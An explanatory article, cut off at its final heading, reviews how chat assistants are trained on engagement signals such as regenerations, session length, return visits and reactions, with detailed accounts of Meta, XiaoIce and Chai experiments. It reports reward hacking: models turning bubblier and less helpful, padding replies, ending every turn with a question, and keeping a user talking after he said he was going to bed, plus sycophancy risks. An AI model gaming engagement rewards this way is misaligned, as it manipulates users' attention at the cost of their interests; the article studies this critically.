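# Regenerations, Session Length and Return Visits as Training Rewards for AI Assistants

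## Ratings, behaviour and how either becomes a training reward

Companies that run AI chat assistants keep changing the models after release, and they use records of what users do to help decide what to change. A few of these records are deliberate judgments, such as a thumbs-up. Most come from ordinary use, such as when someone asks for another answer, writes back, or opens the app again the next day. Either kind can become a reward, which in machine learning is a number the model is trained to increase. Rewards from ordinary use are plentiful and cheap to collect, but people disagree about whether they lead to assistants that serve users better or to assistants that users merely find hard to leave.

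A user asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord. The first draft is too stiff, so she presses the button for another. The second is good enough, and she gives it a thumbs-up. She stays to talk about her flat, her job and a friend, and opens the app again the next morning. The company can log a regeneration (a request for a different answer to the same message), a thumbs-up, a session length of 40 user messages and a return visit.

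She meant only the thumbs-up as a judgment of the chatbot. It is an explicit rating, which the company asks for or the user volunteers. The regeneration, the 40 messages and the morning visit are implicit engagement signals, actions that the company treats as judgments although the user didn't intend them that way. Retention measures return visits across many users as the share of people who are active again on a given later day, such as day 30.

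### Why companies want behaviour as well as ratings

Developers use behaviour as a training reward mostly because there is so much more of it than there are ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding on a reply. At that rate, 1,000 answers yield one heart, while every one of those answers either draws a reply or does not, even when the user never rates anything. Hearts are also a skewed sample. They tended to cluster in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them as a way of saying goodbye.

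It is cheap, too. Explicit ratings interrupt the user and cost money to collect, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out, whereas clicks and copies pile up in the logs anyway. The catch is that a log rarely contains a clear "no". Wang and colleagues write the problem as

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the user copied an answer, $Y^*$ is 1 if she liked it, and $T$ is 1 if she was disposed to act on her opinion at all. A copy appears only when both are 1. No copy could mean that she disliked the answer, or that she liked it and simply read it. The disposition to act also varies with the kind of conversation: people copy factual answers into documents and hardly ever copy small talk. A model that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would conclude that users dislike conversation.

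Wang and colleagues propose estimating liking and disposition separately, which recovers the true preferences if the estimates are right. They tested the method on public rating datasets, hiding labels to imitate a log. This is a weaker test than using a real log because they chose the hiding rule themselves. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small models that learn while in use, starts from the same difficulty that someone or something has to interpret a reaction before a model can learn from it.

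Ratings and behaviour are harder to separate in practice than the definitions suggest. Han and colleagues call the heart an "implicit" signal, though a user who presses it is giving an opinion. They preferred it to the thumbs-up partly because it correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in days 8 to 14, compared with 5% for the thumbs-up. The correlation may not be causal, since people who already like a product will both praise it and come back to it. Even so, the preference for the heart shows that a reward can consist entirely of explicit ratings and still be intended to increase return visits.

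### From a logged action to a changed model

Training a neural network requires knowing how a small change in its weights would change the score. Nobody can compute that for the share of users who return next week. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's character chatbots, gives this as the reason Meta could not optimise its engagement metrics directly. Companies instead use such metrics in three ways: they train a model to approximate them, filter training data with them, or use them to choose which version to release.

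The stand-in is a reward model, a model that predicts a rating or an action. The hearts make a convenient example. Han and colleagues took replies from live traffic, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Because hearts are so rare, they assembled a million examples in which hearts made up 10%. They then trained a language model of 8 billion parameters to output a probability $r(x,y)$ that reply $y$ in conversation $x$ would get a heart, by minimising

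$$-\left[\,s\log r(x,y) + (1-s)\log\bigl(1-r(x,y)\bigr)\right],$$

where $s$ is the label. The penalty is small when the prediction is right and grows steeply when it is confident and wrong. The finished model can score replies that no user has ever read.

The same procedure can also use labels other than hearts. Nie and colleagues tried several, including whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), from the companion-app company Chai, uses labels based on whether users kept talking and whether they asked for a retry.

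With a reward model in hand, a company can leave the chat model alone and use best-of-N selection: generate several answers, score them all, show the user the winner. Or it can train the chat model by reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the chat model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and the second term charges a price, set by $\beta$, for drifting away from the start.

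The reward model is only a stand-in, and training will exploit its errors, raising the measured reward without improving what it is meant to represent. This is called reward hacking. When Han and colleagues gave heart reactions a weight of 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, heart reactions in a live test rose by 28% over a version that gave them no weight. The tone became noticeably bubblier and helpfulness scores fell. They also warn that optimizing too hard for hearts produces closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

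A filter selects the training examples. In rejection sampling, a company takes real user messages, has a model write several answers to each, scores the answers with a reward model and keeps the best one. Nie and colleagues also drop a message if even its best answer scores below a threshold. The chat model then learns to imitate the remaining answers. A cruder filter could use a simple rule instead of a reward model, such as keeping the logged replies that users answered. Either way, the signal determines which answers the chat model imitates but does not appear in the training objective.

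Engagement can also shape a model through release testing, without a reward model or a filter. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to different versions, waits (a week, in the Meta case) and compares how much people used each. Suppose two candidate versions have learned only from ratings by hired annotators, and one ends most of its answers with a question. People tend to answer questions, so its sessions run longer, and the company releases it. The next pair of candidates starts from that version. After several rounds, the model may routinely end its answers with questions, even though the company can truthfully say that it does not train on engagement.

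Choosing between versions by A/B test exerts weaker pressure than training does. One test yields one decision, while the reinforcement learning run for hearts took around 10,000 steps. But A/B testing acts on everything that differs between two versions, including traits nobody thought to measure, and it can use signals that a reward model cannot predict well. Han and colleagues found that across ten versions of the chat model, their heart predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, so Meta could stop a bad candidate before release. They caution that retention is much harder to model this way, because it takes a long time to observe and has little to do with any particular reply. A user who comes back on day 30 has read hundreds of answers, and the log does not show which of them brought her back. Retention is therefore better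 suited to judging whole versions than to scoring single answers, and return visits affected ChatGPT in 2025 through the choice between versions.

### Earlier uses in recommendation and social chatbots

Search engines and recommender systems were treating clicks, purchases and viewing time as signs of preference in the 2000s, before large language models. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender for television programmes that had viewing records but no ratings. The researchers cautioned that such records are ambiguous. Someone who has not watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and someone whose television is tuned to a channel may be asleep.

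Their main idea was to split each record in two. If $r_{ui}$ is the number of times user $u$ watched show $i$ in full, then the preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 when $r_{ui}$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the confidence in that preference is

$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\, r_{ui}.$$

With $\alpha = 40$, which worked well in Hu and colleagues' experiments, two viewings give a confidence of 81 and no viewing gives 1. The system minimises the sum of $c_{ui}(p_{ui} - \hat p_{ui})^2$, plus a term that keeps the model simple, where $\hat p_{ui}$ is its prediction. A wrong guess about a show that someone watched twice therefore adds far more to the sum than an equally wrong guess about one she never saw, but the target for a watched show stays at 1 however often she watches it. Hu and colleagues note that a person's favourite may be a film she sees once, while she watches a series every week that she merely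 likes. By the same reasoning, 40 messages are firmer evidence than ten that a user got something out of a conversation, but they do not show that she liked it four times as much.

Microsoft launched the social chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) names conversation-turns per session (CPS) as the measure of success and the design target, with more turns counted as better. The paper describes chat as a sequence of decisions with expected CPS as the reward. In practice, much of the system consisted of hand-written rules and separately trained parts, and A/B tests on CPS and the number of active users helped decide which new parts were improvements. XiaoIce is therefore an early example of engagement shaping a chatbot through release decisions.

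Average CPS rose from 5 in the first generation to 23 in the fourth, and stayed there through the sixth in 2018. Zhou and colleagues compare this with a figure of 9 for conversations between humans and count it as a success. They recognized that the number could mislead, since a bot can stretch a conversation with replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?", while a useful skill such as controlling the lights shortens it. They therefore averaged CPS over one to six months, on the theory that a tiresome bot eventually loses its users. This helps somewhat, but the average still measures session length. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), which discusses XiaoIce, notes that information systems usually take turns per session as the short-term signal and sessions per user as the long-term one. Short-term and long-term signals can diverge. For example, one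 XiaoIce module for reading users' emotions left CPS roughly unchanged, while active users in the test on the social network Weibo grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

XiaoIce's topic manager shows the behaviour that a target of this kind rewards. It changed the subject when the user showed signs of boredom, such as replying "OK" or "I see". In a month-long test, it raised the core chat function's conversation turns per session (CPS) by 0.5. Zhou and colleagues' example of it working well is a conversation in which the user has said he is going to bed and XiaoIce keeps him talking about a singer. The designers cut sessions off after 30 minutes to protect users' health, having found one text conversation that ran for more than 29 hours.

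XiaoIce's engineers made changes to the system and used CPS to evaluate them. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used users' behaviour directly as a training reward. They let people chat online with more than 40 small dialogue models, collected 14,232 exchanges, and computed rewards from how positive the user sounded, how many words they typed, how long the conversation lasted and how many times they wrote "ha". They also rewarded the models for asking questions. A model trained only to maximise the total reward asked a question on every turn and padded each reply to the maximum length, but its sentences made little sense. When a penalty for straying from the original model was added, the language stayed realistic and the models became more cheerful and supportive.

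Jaques and colleagues trained separate models on one reward each and had paid testers score them on five seven-point scales, for a possible total of 35. The model trained on users' positive sentiment scored 15.4, the one trained on conversation length 13.6 and the one trained on up- and downvotes 13.0. They concluded that learning from implicit signals scales better than learning from votes, because people did not vote often enough even when told to. The margins of error were about 1.5 to 1.8 points either way, so the lead of sentiment is suggestive and the gap between length and votes is too small to show a difference.

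A larger follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), weakened the case. It used 45,179 exchanges and first checked which of some 30 candidate rewards were higher for replies that users had upvoted. Conversation length was not among them. When the researchers again trained bots on single rewards, the bot trained on votes scored 14.5 and the one trained on user sentiment scored 14.4. The best of the single-reward bots, at 15.5, was penalised for repeating itself, which is not a user reaction. The baseline model, with no reinforcement learning, scored 16.0. The researchers still held that votes are too sparse to train on effectively, and they left open what a chatbot should optimise instead.

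## What regenerations, session length and return visits record

A user who asks an assistant for a letter to her landlord may regenerate it because the first version was bad, or because it was fine and she was curious what else she could get. The log records the same button press in both cases. Every signal that companies train on is ambiguous, but some are much more ambiguous than others. The degree depends largely on how many answers the user had seen before she acted, and on how many things besides the answers could have made her act.

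### Regeneration

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* defines the retry rate as the fraction of a chatbot's replies that users regenerated at least once:

$$\text{RetryRate} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} G(r),$$

where $R$ is the set of all replies and $G(r)$ is 1 if the user asked for a replacement for $r$ and 0 otherwise. Chai treats a regenerated reply as a failure and every other reply as acceptable.

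The second assumption is weaker. A user who closes the app in disgust doesn't press the regenerate button first, so the reply enters the training data as a success. A reply that a user corrects by typing "shorter, please" also enters as a success.

The first assumption fails when people want variety. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from user conversations, has a category for repeated attempts that carry no feedback. In one example, a user asks for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, and then writes "give me 20 more". The user may have disliked all 40, or may be happy with them and want a longer list. A company that counted every such request as a failure would mark its model down on brainstorming and fiction, where people often want several answers even if the first was good.

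A regeneration is useful because it concerns one particular answer and leaves the company with two answers to the same message. It doesn't show that the second answer was better. To judge that, the company also needs to know which answer the user continued with.

### Replies and session length

The simplest engagement label is 1 if the user writes back and 0 if she doesn't. Meta's version gives her ten minutes. Chai's has no stated time limit and counts messages instead, so that a reply earns a 1 if at least $K$ user messages follow it. Session length is the same idea applied to a whole conversation. Chai averages it over a set of sessions $D$,

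$$\text{MCL} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{C \in D} |C|,$$

where $|C|$ is the number of user messages in session $C$ and MCL stands for mean conversation length. The company's reasoning is that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and are more likely to come back.

People also talk for longer when the chatbot replies quickly. When Chai delayed an unchanged model's replies by one second, mean conversation length fell by 3.01%, and with a two-second delay it fell by 6.10%. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports the same effect on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. Hard questions tend to take longer to answer, so the researchers looked at days when a model was slow for everybody. Doubling the wait cut the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from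 a base of 23.1%, and most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Slower replies also made users less likely to write again in a sample of 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a public log of everyday ChatGPT use, but most of that drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest. Users who did continue after a slow reply also took longer to send their next message, so a reward that counted only messages sent within a time limit would penalise slow answers twice.

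Explicit ratings are distorted too. To save money, compar:IA sometimes showed visitors a stored answer all at once instead of letting the text unfold on the screen. Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters called the instant version more superficial and more often incorrect. Showing the text at once had no detectable effect on whether they asked a second question. Waiting for an answer that was already unfolding led to fewer follow-up questions but no detectable change in the votes. A company that switched from votes to replies would therefore replace one irrelevant influence, how the text appears, with another, the wait.

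Whether a user writes again depends far more on the reply's position in the conversation than on its speed. In the WildChat data, users wrote again after 17.6% of first replies and 73.5% of later ones, presumably mainly because people with a single question have left by the second reply. This position effect does little harm in best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer the same message. It does more harm in a filter that keeps every reply above a fixed score, because a model that accurately predicts whether users will write again will give most first replies a low score regardless of their quality.

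Sessions can also run long because the chatbot keeps getting the answer wrong. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) reports that satisfaction fell most sharply when users kept up a steady effort while the model's answers drifted further from what they had asked. Satisfaction was highest when a conversation started poorly and then became stable. Both kinds of session can run to 40 messages, so length alone doesn't distinguish them.

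For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) went through 34 WildChat conversations by hand and marked every user message that commented on the previous answer. Among messages in the fifth turn or later, 85 of 86 did so, and praise was rare. The sample is small, and their definition of negative feedback is broad, since it includes asking for a detail that the answer left out. Still, those late turns make it hard to treat a long session with an assistant as a sign of absorption. Chai's users, who come to chat with friends and fictional characters, are more likely to stay because they are enjoying themselves.

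Short sessions are no easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues note that a user may stop because the chatbot has answered her question. A reward for session length would penalize that answer and favor one that gave her half of what she needed and offered the rest on request.

### Return visits and the problem of credit

Chai counts days from a user's first conversation and usually measures retention on day 30. Under a strict reading, someone who used the app on days 29 and 31 but not on day 30 counts as lost. The test is slow and expensive because each group of users must stay on the same model for the whole month. Chai calls retention the overall metric that commercial companies will often aim to optimise, which makes sense because users who leave stop bringing in money.

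Many things besides usefulness can bring a user back a month later, and each return adds one to the same count. The woman with the landlord may open the app on day 30 because it has been useful, or because she now opens it every morning with her coffee. Past use can build up a tendency to return, called a habit stock, that persists after the answers have got worse. A notification may also have prompted her, or she may be having a terrible week and have nobody else to talk to.

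Even if only the answers mattered, it would be very hard to tell which ones. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem: when a result follows many actions, how much of it does each action deserve? Suppose a user reads $n$ answers in a month, and each adds an independent and equally variable amount to her inclination to return. The correlation between one answer's contribution and the total is then

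$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

At ten answers a day for 30 days, $n$ is 300 and $\rho$ is about 0.06. The number of users needed to detect a small correlation grows roughly as $1/\rho^2$, which here is $n$. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out notifications and terrible weeks.

The same arithmetic explains why return visits can still be useful in an A/B test. If a new version improves every answer by an amount $\delta$, the total rises by $n\delta$, while the random spread in the total grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so improvements too small to see in any single answer can become visible over a month. The test shows that one version brings more people back, but not what about the answers caused this or whether it was good for them.

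Labeling every answer a returning user received as good gives the answer that annoyed her the same label as the one she loved. A reward model trained on these labels would mostly learn what kind of people come back and what they talk about.

A user's reply is much closer to its cause, but it has a milder form of the same problem. Someone may answer a dull eighth message because the first seven were good. Chai's $K$ is a guess about how many of the chatbot's latest messages are to blame when a conversation ends. $K=1$ means only the last message, and $K=4$ means the last four.

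Chen and colleagues found that slow answers reduced follow-up questions, but they could not distinguish the effect on returning within seven days from zero (an estimated −0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5). People may forgive a slow answer by the next day, or the effect may be too small to detect among everything else that brings them back.

### Reading what users type

The mere fact that a user replied is ambiguous, so an obvious remedy is to read the reply. Many papers call a reply like "that's wrong" implicit feedback, but it states a judgment, so it is closer to an explicit rating than to an engagement signal. Rephrasing a question is a better example of an implicit signal. Earlier work used cruder signals. According to Liu and colleagues, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured satisfaction with features such as the length of the user's response. But a long message can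 be an enthusiastic story or a detailed list of the chatbot's mistakes.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such comments into five types. They looked at 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million chats with 25 models, and kept 223 after filtering. In these they found 101 pieces of feedback:

- 37 in which the user repeated or rephrased the request
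- 24 requests for clarification
- 18 complaints that explained how to fix the error
- 13 complaints that didn't
- 9 expressions of praise

It makes sense that praise comes last. Correcting a chatbot gets you a better answer, and thanking it gets you nothing.

They then had a language model look for feedback automatically. It flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed over 40% of the real cases. Many of the errors were debatable. When a user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked whether he could build one on his own computer, the model labeled the second question a request for clarification, while the human annotator labeled it a new topic. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which tries to learn individual users' preferences from their conversations, faces the same ambiguity about what a follow-up means. It assumes that when a message carries feedback, the next answer will on average please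 the user more than the last one did, but it allows that a follow-up may simply move the task along. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), on developers' messages to a coding assistant, uses a "cannot judge" label for unclear cases, such as when someone pastes in a new error message without comment.

Despite the noise, Don-Yehiya and colleagues got encouraging results from training on 8,448 answers that had drawn praise. A human annotator preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had not been trained for conversation, so almost any decent set of chat replies might have helped.

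Liu and colleagues ran a harder test of whether complaints carry useful information. For each experiment, they took 20,000 conversations and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write three sets of new answers: one to randomly chosen messages, one to messages whose original answers had drawn complaints, and one to those same messages with the complaint included in the prompt. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on these answers. If the complaints were useful, the third set should have worked best.

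Training on new answers that took users' complaints into account gave the highest score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, in three of the four combinations of model and log. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 with this method, compared with 6.38 after training on the messages that had drawn complaints without taking the complaints into account, and 6.19 after training on random messages. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more demanding, the same method came last in all four combinations. Vicuna scored 23.38, compared with 28.74 after training on random messages and 26.0 before any training. Mistral scored 31.80, compared with 56.16 after training on random messages.

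Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's questions are already clear about what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. The quality of the labels may also have contributed, since the team's detector found only 36% of the feedback when tested on fully annotated conversations.

Praise is also a doubtful reward, because it can follow good work in one log and rule-breaking in another. In the LMSYS log, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read them, they found many attempts at "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules and praises it when it complies. In WildChat, by contrast, praise followed the best prompts.

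Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who devised the five-part scheme, disagreed with the pessimistic reading. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), they had models revise 1,000 real answers with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. For the cases where only the revision that used the complaint had worked, they asked a strong model which revision was better. It picked the successful revision in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Liu and colleagues had relied on a reward model and GPT-4 to score answers, so their methods may have hidden some of the benefit of user feedback.

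This is a fair objection to that kind of scoring, but it leaves much of the dispute unresolved. Repairing an answer after reading the complaint is much easier than learning from the complaint how to answer the next person. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a real complaint had been resolved. And before the test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan after all. Only 47.9% of the complaints remained. Training a general assistant on the removed complaints would teach it individual users' tastes.

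### Whether the complaint was fair

Complaints can also be unfair, and *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) labels these separately. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's senior software engineers worked with a coding assistant. A language model labeled each engineer's reply as positive, neutral or negative, and as fair or unreasonable. It labeled a reply negative and unreasonable if the engineer rejected work that did what they had asked.

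After the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The model considered 98.9% of the engineers' judgments reasonable and flagged about 0.8% of the negative ones as unfair. Such a low rate may not hold elsewhere, because these were experts judging code, which either runs or doesn't. If a chatbot tells someone that his business plan won't work and he objects, a reward based on his reaction will favour sycophancy unless something separates fair complaints from unfair ones. The model that judged fairness also had only the transcript and didn't know what the engineer had in mind.

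The team compared ordinary imitation of the logged sessions with a method that makes passages more likely if they drew approval and less likely if they drew a complaint. The second method raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Leaving out the passages that had drawn complaints made the model worse than imitating everything, because a long piece of work that ends in a complaint is still mostly sound. The comparison shows that knowing what users approved of is useful, but it does not isolate what the fairness label adds.

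### Mouse and gaze

Users' gaze and mouse movements as they read can also reveal something about their preferences. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 paid online workers as they asked chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. The site estimated each worker's gaze from webcam video and logged it with mouse position about every tenth of a second. In 695 cases the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better.

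Models that had only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, barely above chance. A model that used reading behaviour reached 64%. Its accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. These figures are probably a little high because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all of the data, including the cases they later tested on. With every feature left in, accuracy was 61%.

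The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Training on predictions from mouse data improved answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, as judged by another model, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text and 0.11 for the workers' own stated choices. Behaviour seems to beat stated choices here, but the comparison wasn't quite even, because the training method could give more weight to confident predictions and the stated choices came without any measure of confidence. Adding gaze data to the mouse data made the predictions more accurate but cut the improvement to 0.19, which the researchers attributed to noise in the gaze data.

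Much of the mouse data reflects scrolling. Mouse position followed the eyes closely on medium and long answers, where people had to scroll to keep reading, but only weakly on short ones. The model relied on signs such as how long someone spent on an answer and how far down they got. People tend to finish answers they like, but they also spend time on answers they find confusing, so an assistant rewarded for holding their attention could learn to write answers that take longer to read.

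The last column of the table is an inference about what would happen if a company rewarded each signal on its own.

| Signal | Delay after the answer | Rival causes | Likely bias as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | Usually short | Curiosity; wanting more ideas or another version | Against creative work; misses users who leave without pressing the button |
| Reply within a time limit | Minutes | Speed; position in the conversation; a need to correct the answer | Towards questions and unfinished answers |
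| Session length | Until the session ends | Repeated failure; a long task; speed | Against answers that settle the matter at once |
| Return on day 30 | Up to 30 days, with hundreds of answers in between | Routine; notifications; distress | Towards the users and topics that come back anyway |
| Comments in the next message | One message | Personal taste; unfair blame; praise for breaking rules | Towards giving in to whoever comments |
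| Mouse and gaze | None, as the user is still reading | Scrolling; page layout; confusion | Towards text that takes longer to read |

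## Training on replies and regenerations: the Chai experiments

Chai has tested replies and regenerations as training rewards with its own users, first separately and then together. Robert Irvine and colleagues at the company described the experiments in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (March 2023), which is still the fullest public account of the method.

Engagement shaped Chai's product before the company had a reward model. In a January 2025 Latent Space interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, founder William Beauchamp recalls that his first chatbots read out the news and suggested recipes, and that almost nobody used them. Then his sister built a therapist bot. The next day the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it. Beauchamp decided that people wanted conversation, and the company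 built its product around that.

The 2023 experiments used old models. The chat model, GPT-J, dates from 2021 and has 6 billion parameters. The reward models are mostly versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the one in the main test has 124 million parameters. A model like GPT-J writes many dull or confused replies, so a filter can help a lot just by removing the worst of them. The same filter would probably help less with a current model. The differences between the signals are more likely to hold for current models than the size of the gains.

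### Turning a log into labels

Each row of Chai's training data contains one chatbot answer and the conversation before it. It also records how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether she regenerated the answer, and any star rating she gave it. Fixed rules use these records to label each answer 1 if it was engaging or 0 if it was a failure.

The continuation rule blames the end of a conversation on the last $K$ answers. If the conversation has $n$ answers, answer $i$ gets the label

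$$y_i^{\text{cont}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le n-K,\\ 0 & \text{if } i > n-K. \end{cases}$$

(The formula printed in the paper puts answer $n-K+1$ in both classes, but the text settles that the last $K$ answers get a 0.) The no-retry rule ignores where the conversation ended and looks only at the button:

$$y_i^{\text{keep}} = 1 - G(r_i),$$

with $G$ defined as in the retry rate. The combined label is the product of the two, so an answer has to pass both tests.

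Suppose a user gets six answers from a character, regenerates the third and leaves after the sixth, and that $K=2$.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages that followed | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Continuation label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No-retry label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The continuation rule gives the third answer a 1 because the user kept talking, even though she had discarded that answer. She left after reading the sixth answer, but the no-retry rule still gives it a 1. Only the combined label counts both as failures. It also counts the fifth answer as a failure, although she replied to it, on the theory that people get bored shortly before they leave.

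Chai tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for $K$ and found that 2 worked best. The paper has an "X" where the number for the size of the advantage should be.

### Choosing the best of four answers

The reward model predicts the label from the last 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the conversation, up to and including the answer. Doubling the limit to 512 brought no gain.

Chai used this score to choose the best of four candidate replies from GPT-J (best-of-N selection with $N=4$), not to change the model's weights. It had already fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, after finding that ordinary dialogue data made the model bland.

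Best-of-four selection puts fairly weak pressure on the answers users see. If the chat model writes a particular answer with probability $p$, best-of-four shows it with probability at most $4p$, however highly the reward model scores it. But selection can still make an already common habit much more common. Suppose the chat model ends a fifth of its answers with a question and the reward model always scores those highest. The user will then see a question whenever at least one of the four candidates ends with one, which happens $1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$ of the time. With 16 candidates, the figure is 97%.

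Using eight candidates instead of four raised mean conversation length by 6.9%, and using 16 raised it by 13.6%. Chai stayed with four because doubling the candidates doubles the cost of each answer and can make users wait. Each added second of delay shortened sessions by about 3%, so a little over two extra seconds would have cancelled the gain from using eight.

### What the short tests measured

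Most of Chai's tests lasted twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions by then. They compared session length with and without a reward model. But lengths on the app vary so much that a plain average is hard to use. Of 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022, half ran to ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000. The number of conversations of length $L$ falls off roughly as $L^{-1.8}$. A true power law with that slope has no finite mean, since

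$$\sum_L L \cdot L^{-1.8} = \sum_L L^{-0.8}$$

grows without limit. In a real sample, the average depends heavily on which marathon conversations happen to be in it.

Chai dealt with this by excluding every conversation of more than 100 messages. This made the averages steadier but removed the sessions most relevant to concerns about compulsive use. Under this rule, if a reward model stretched a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation would be dropped from the sample, lowering the reported average.

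Training the reward model on ten times as many rows added about 11 percentage points to the gain in session length, compared with about 5 for giving it ten times as many parameters. With 12 million rows, training on continuation labels raised session length by 50.9%, and training on no-retry labels raised it by 20.6%. Chai also compared its version of GPT-J with Pygmalion, a version fine-tuned by other developers. Switching to Pygmalion lengthened sessions by 16.4%, and adding a 124-million-parameter reward model to Chai's own version lengthened them by 36.9%. Using Pygmalion with the reward model lengthened them by 54.3%, close to the sum of the two separate gains.

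### Thirty days with each reward

In its main test, Chai assigned new users to four groups and kept each group on the same system for a month. One group used the chatbot without a reward model. The other three used it with a reward model trained on continuation, on the absence of a retry, or on both. The table shows changes relative to the first group.

| Reward | Session length | Share of answers regenerated | Day-30 retention |
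|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These figures are relative changes, and the paper does not give the underlying rates. If 10% of the control group were still active on day 30, a 30.3% rise would mean that about 13% of the combined-reward group were still active.

The reward that lengthened sessions the most improved retention the least. Retention improved about twice as much, by a further 12.6 points, with the reward that barely lengthened sessions. If the margins are standard errors, that difference is about twice its uncertainty, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The combined reward's 5.6-point lead over the no-retry reward is small enough to be chance.

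A company that used session length as a quick substitute for retention would have ranked the three rewards wrongly. Chai risked this mistake because its rule was to run a month-long retention test only when a reward model beat the previous best on session length. A reward with a gain of 3.6% in session length would not normally have been tested for retention. The same assumption appears in the paper's abstract, where a rise of up to 70% in session length "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The model that raised retention by 30.3% had lengthened sessions by only 16.8%.

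Irvine and colleagues tested whether the retry signal would improve retention independently of session length, and it seems to have done so. They do not establish why. One guess is that a bad answer seldom ends the current conversation, because the user can ask for another, but that enough bad answers put users off the app. The regeneration figures don't fit this guess neatly. All three rewards cut regenerations by about the same amount, and the continuation reward cut them slightly more than the reward trained for that purpose, so the retry rate did not capture whatever brought people back.

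A newer test also found that time spent and return visits do not always change together. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week live comparison with about 6,700 users per version. Retention was higher with the new model on days 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a difference of 2.6 percentage points on day 7, but active minutes per user did not change. The method differed from Chai's, so this is not a replication, but it makes Chai's result less likely to be a quirk of GPT-J.

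Chai did not measure well-being in any of the four groups, so the test cannot show whether the extra people who came back on day 30 were better off for returning.

### Star ratings as the reward

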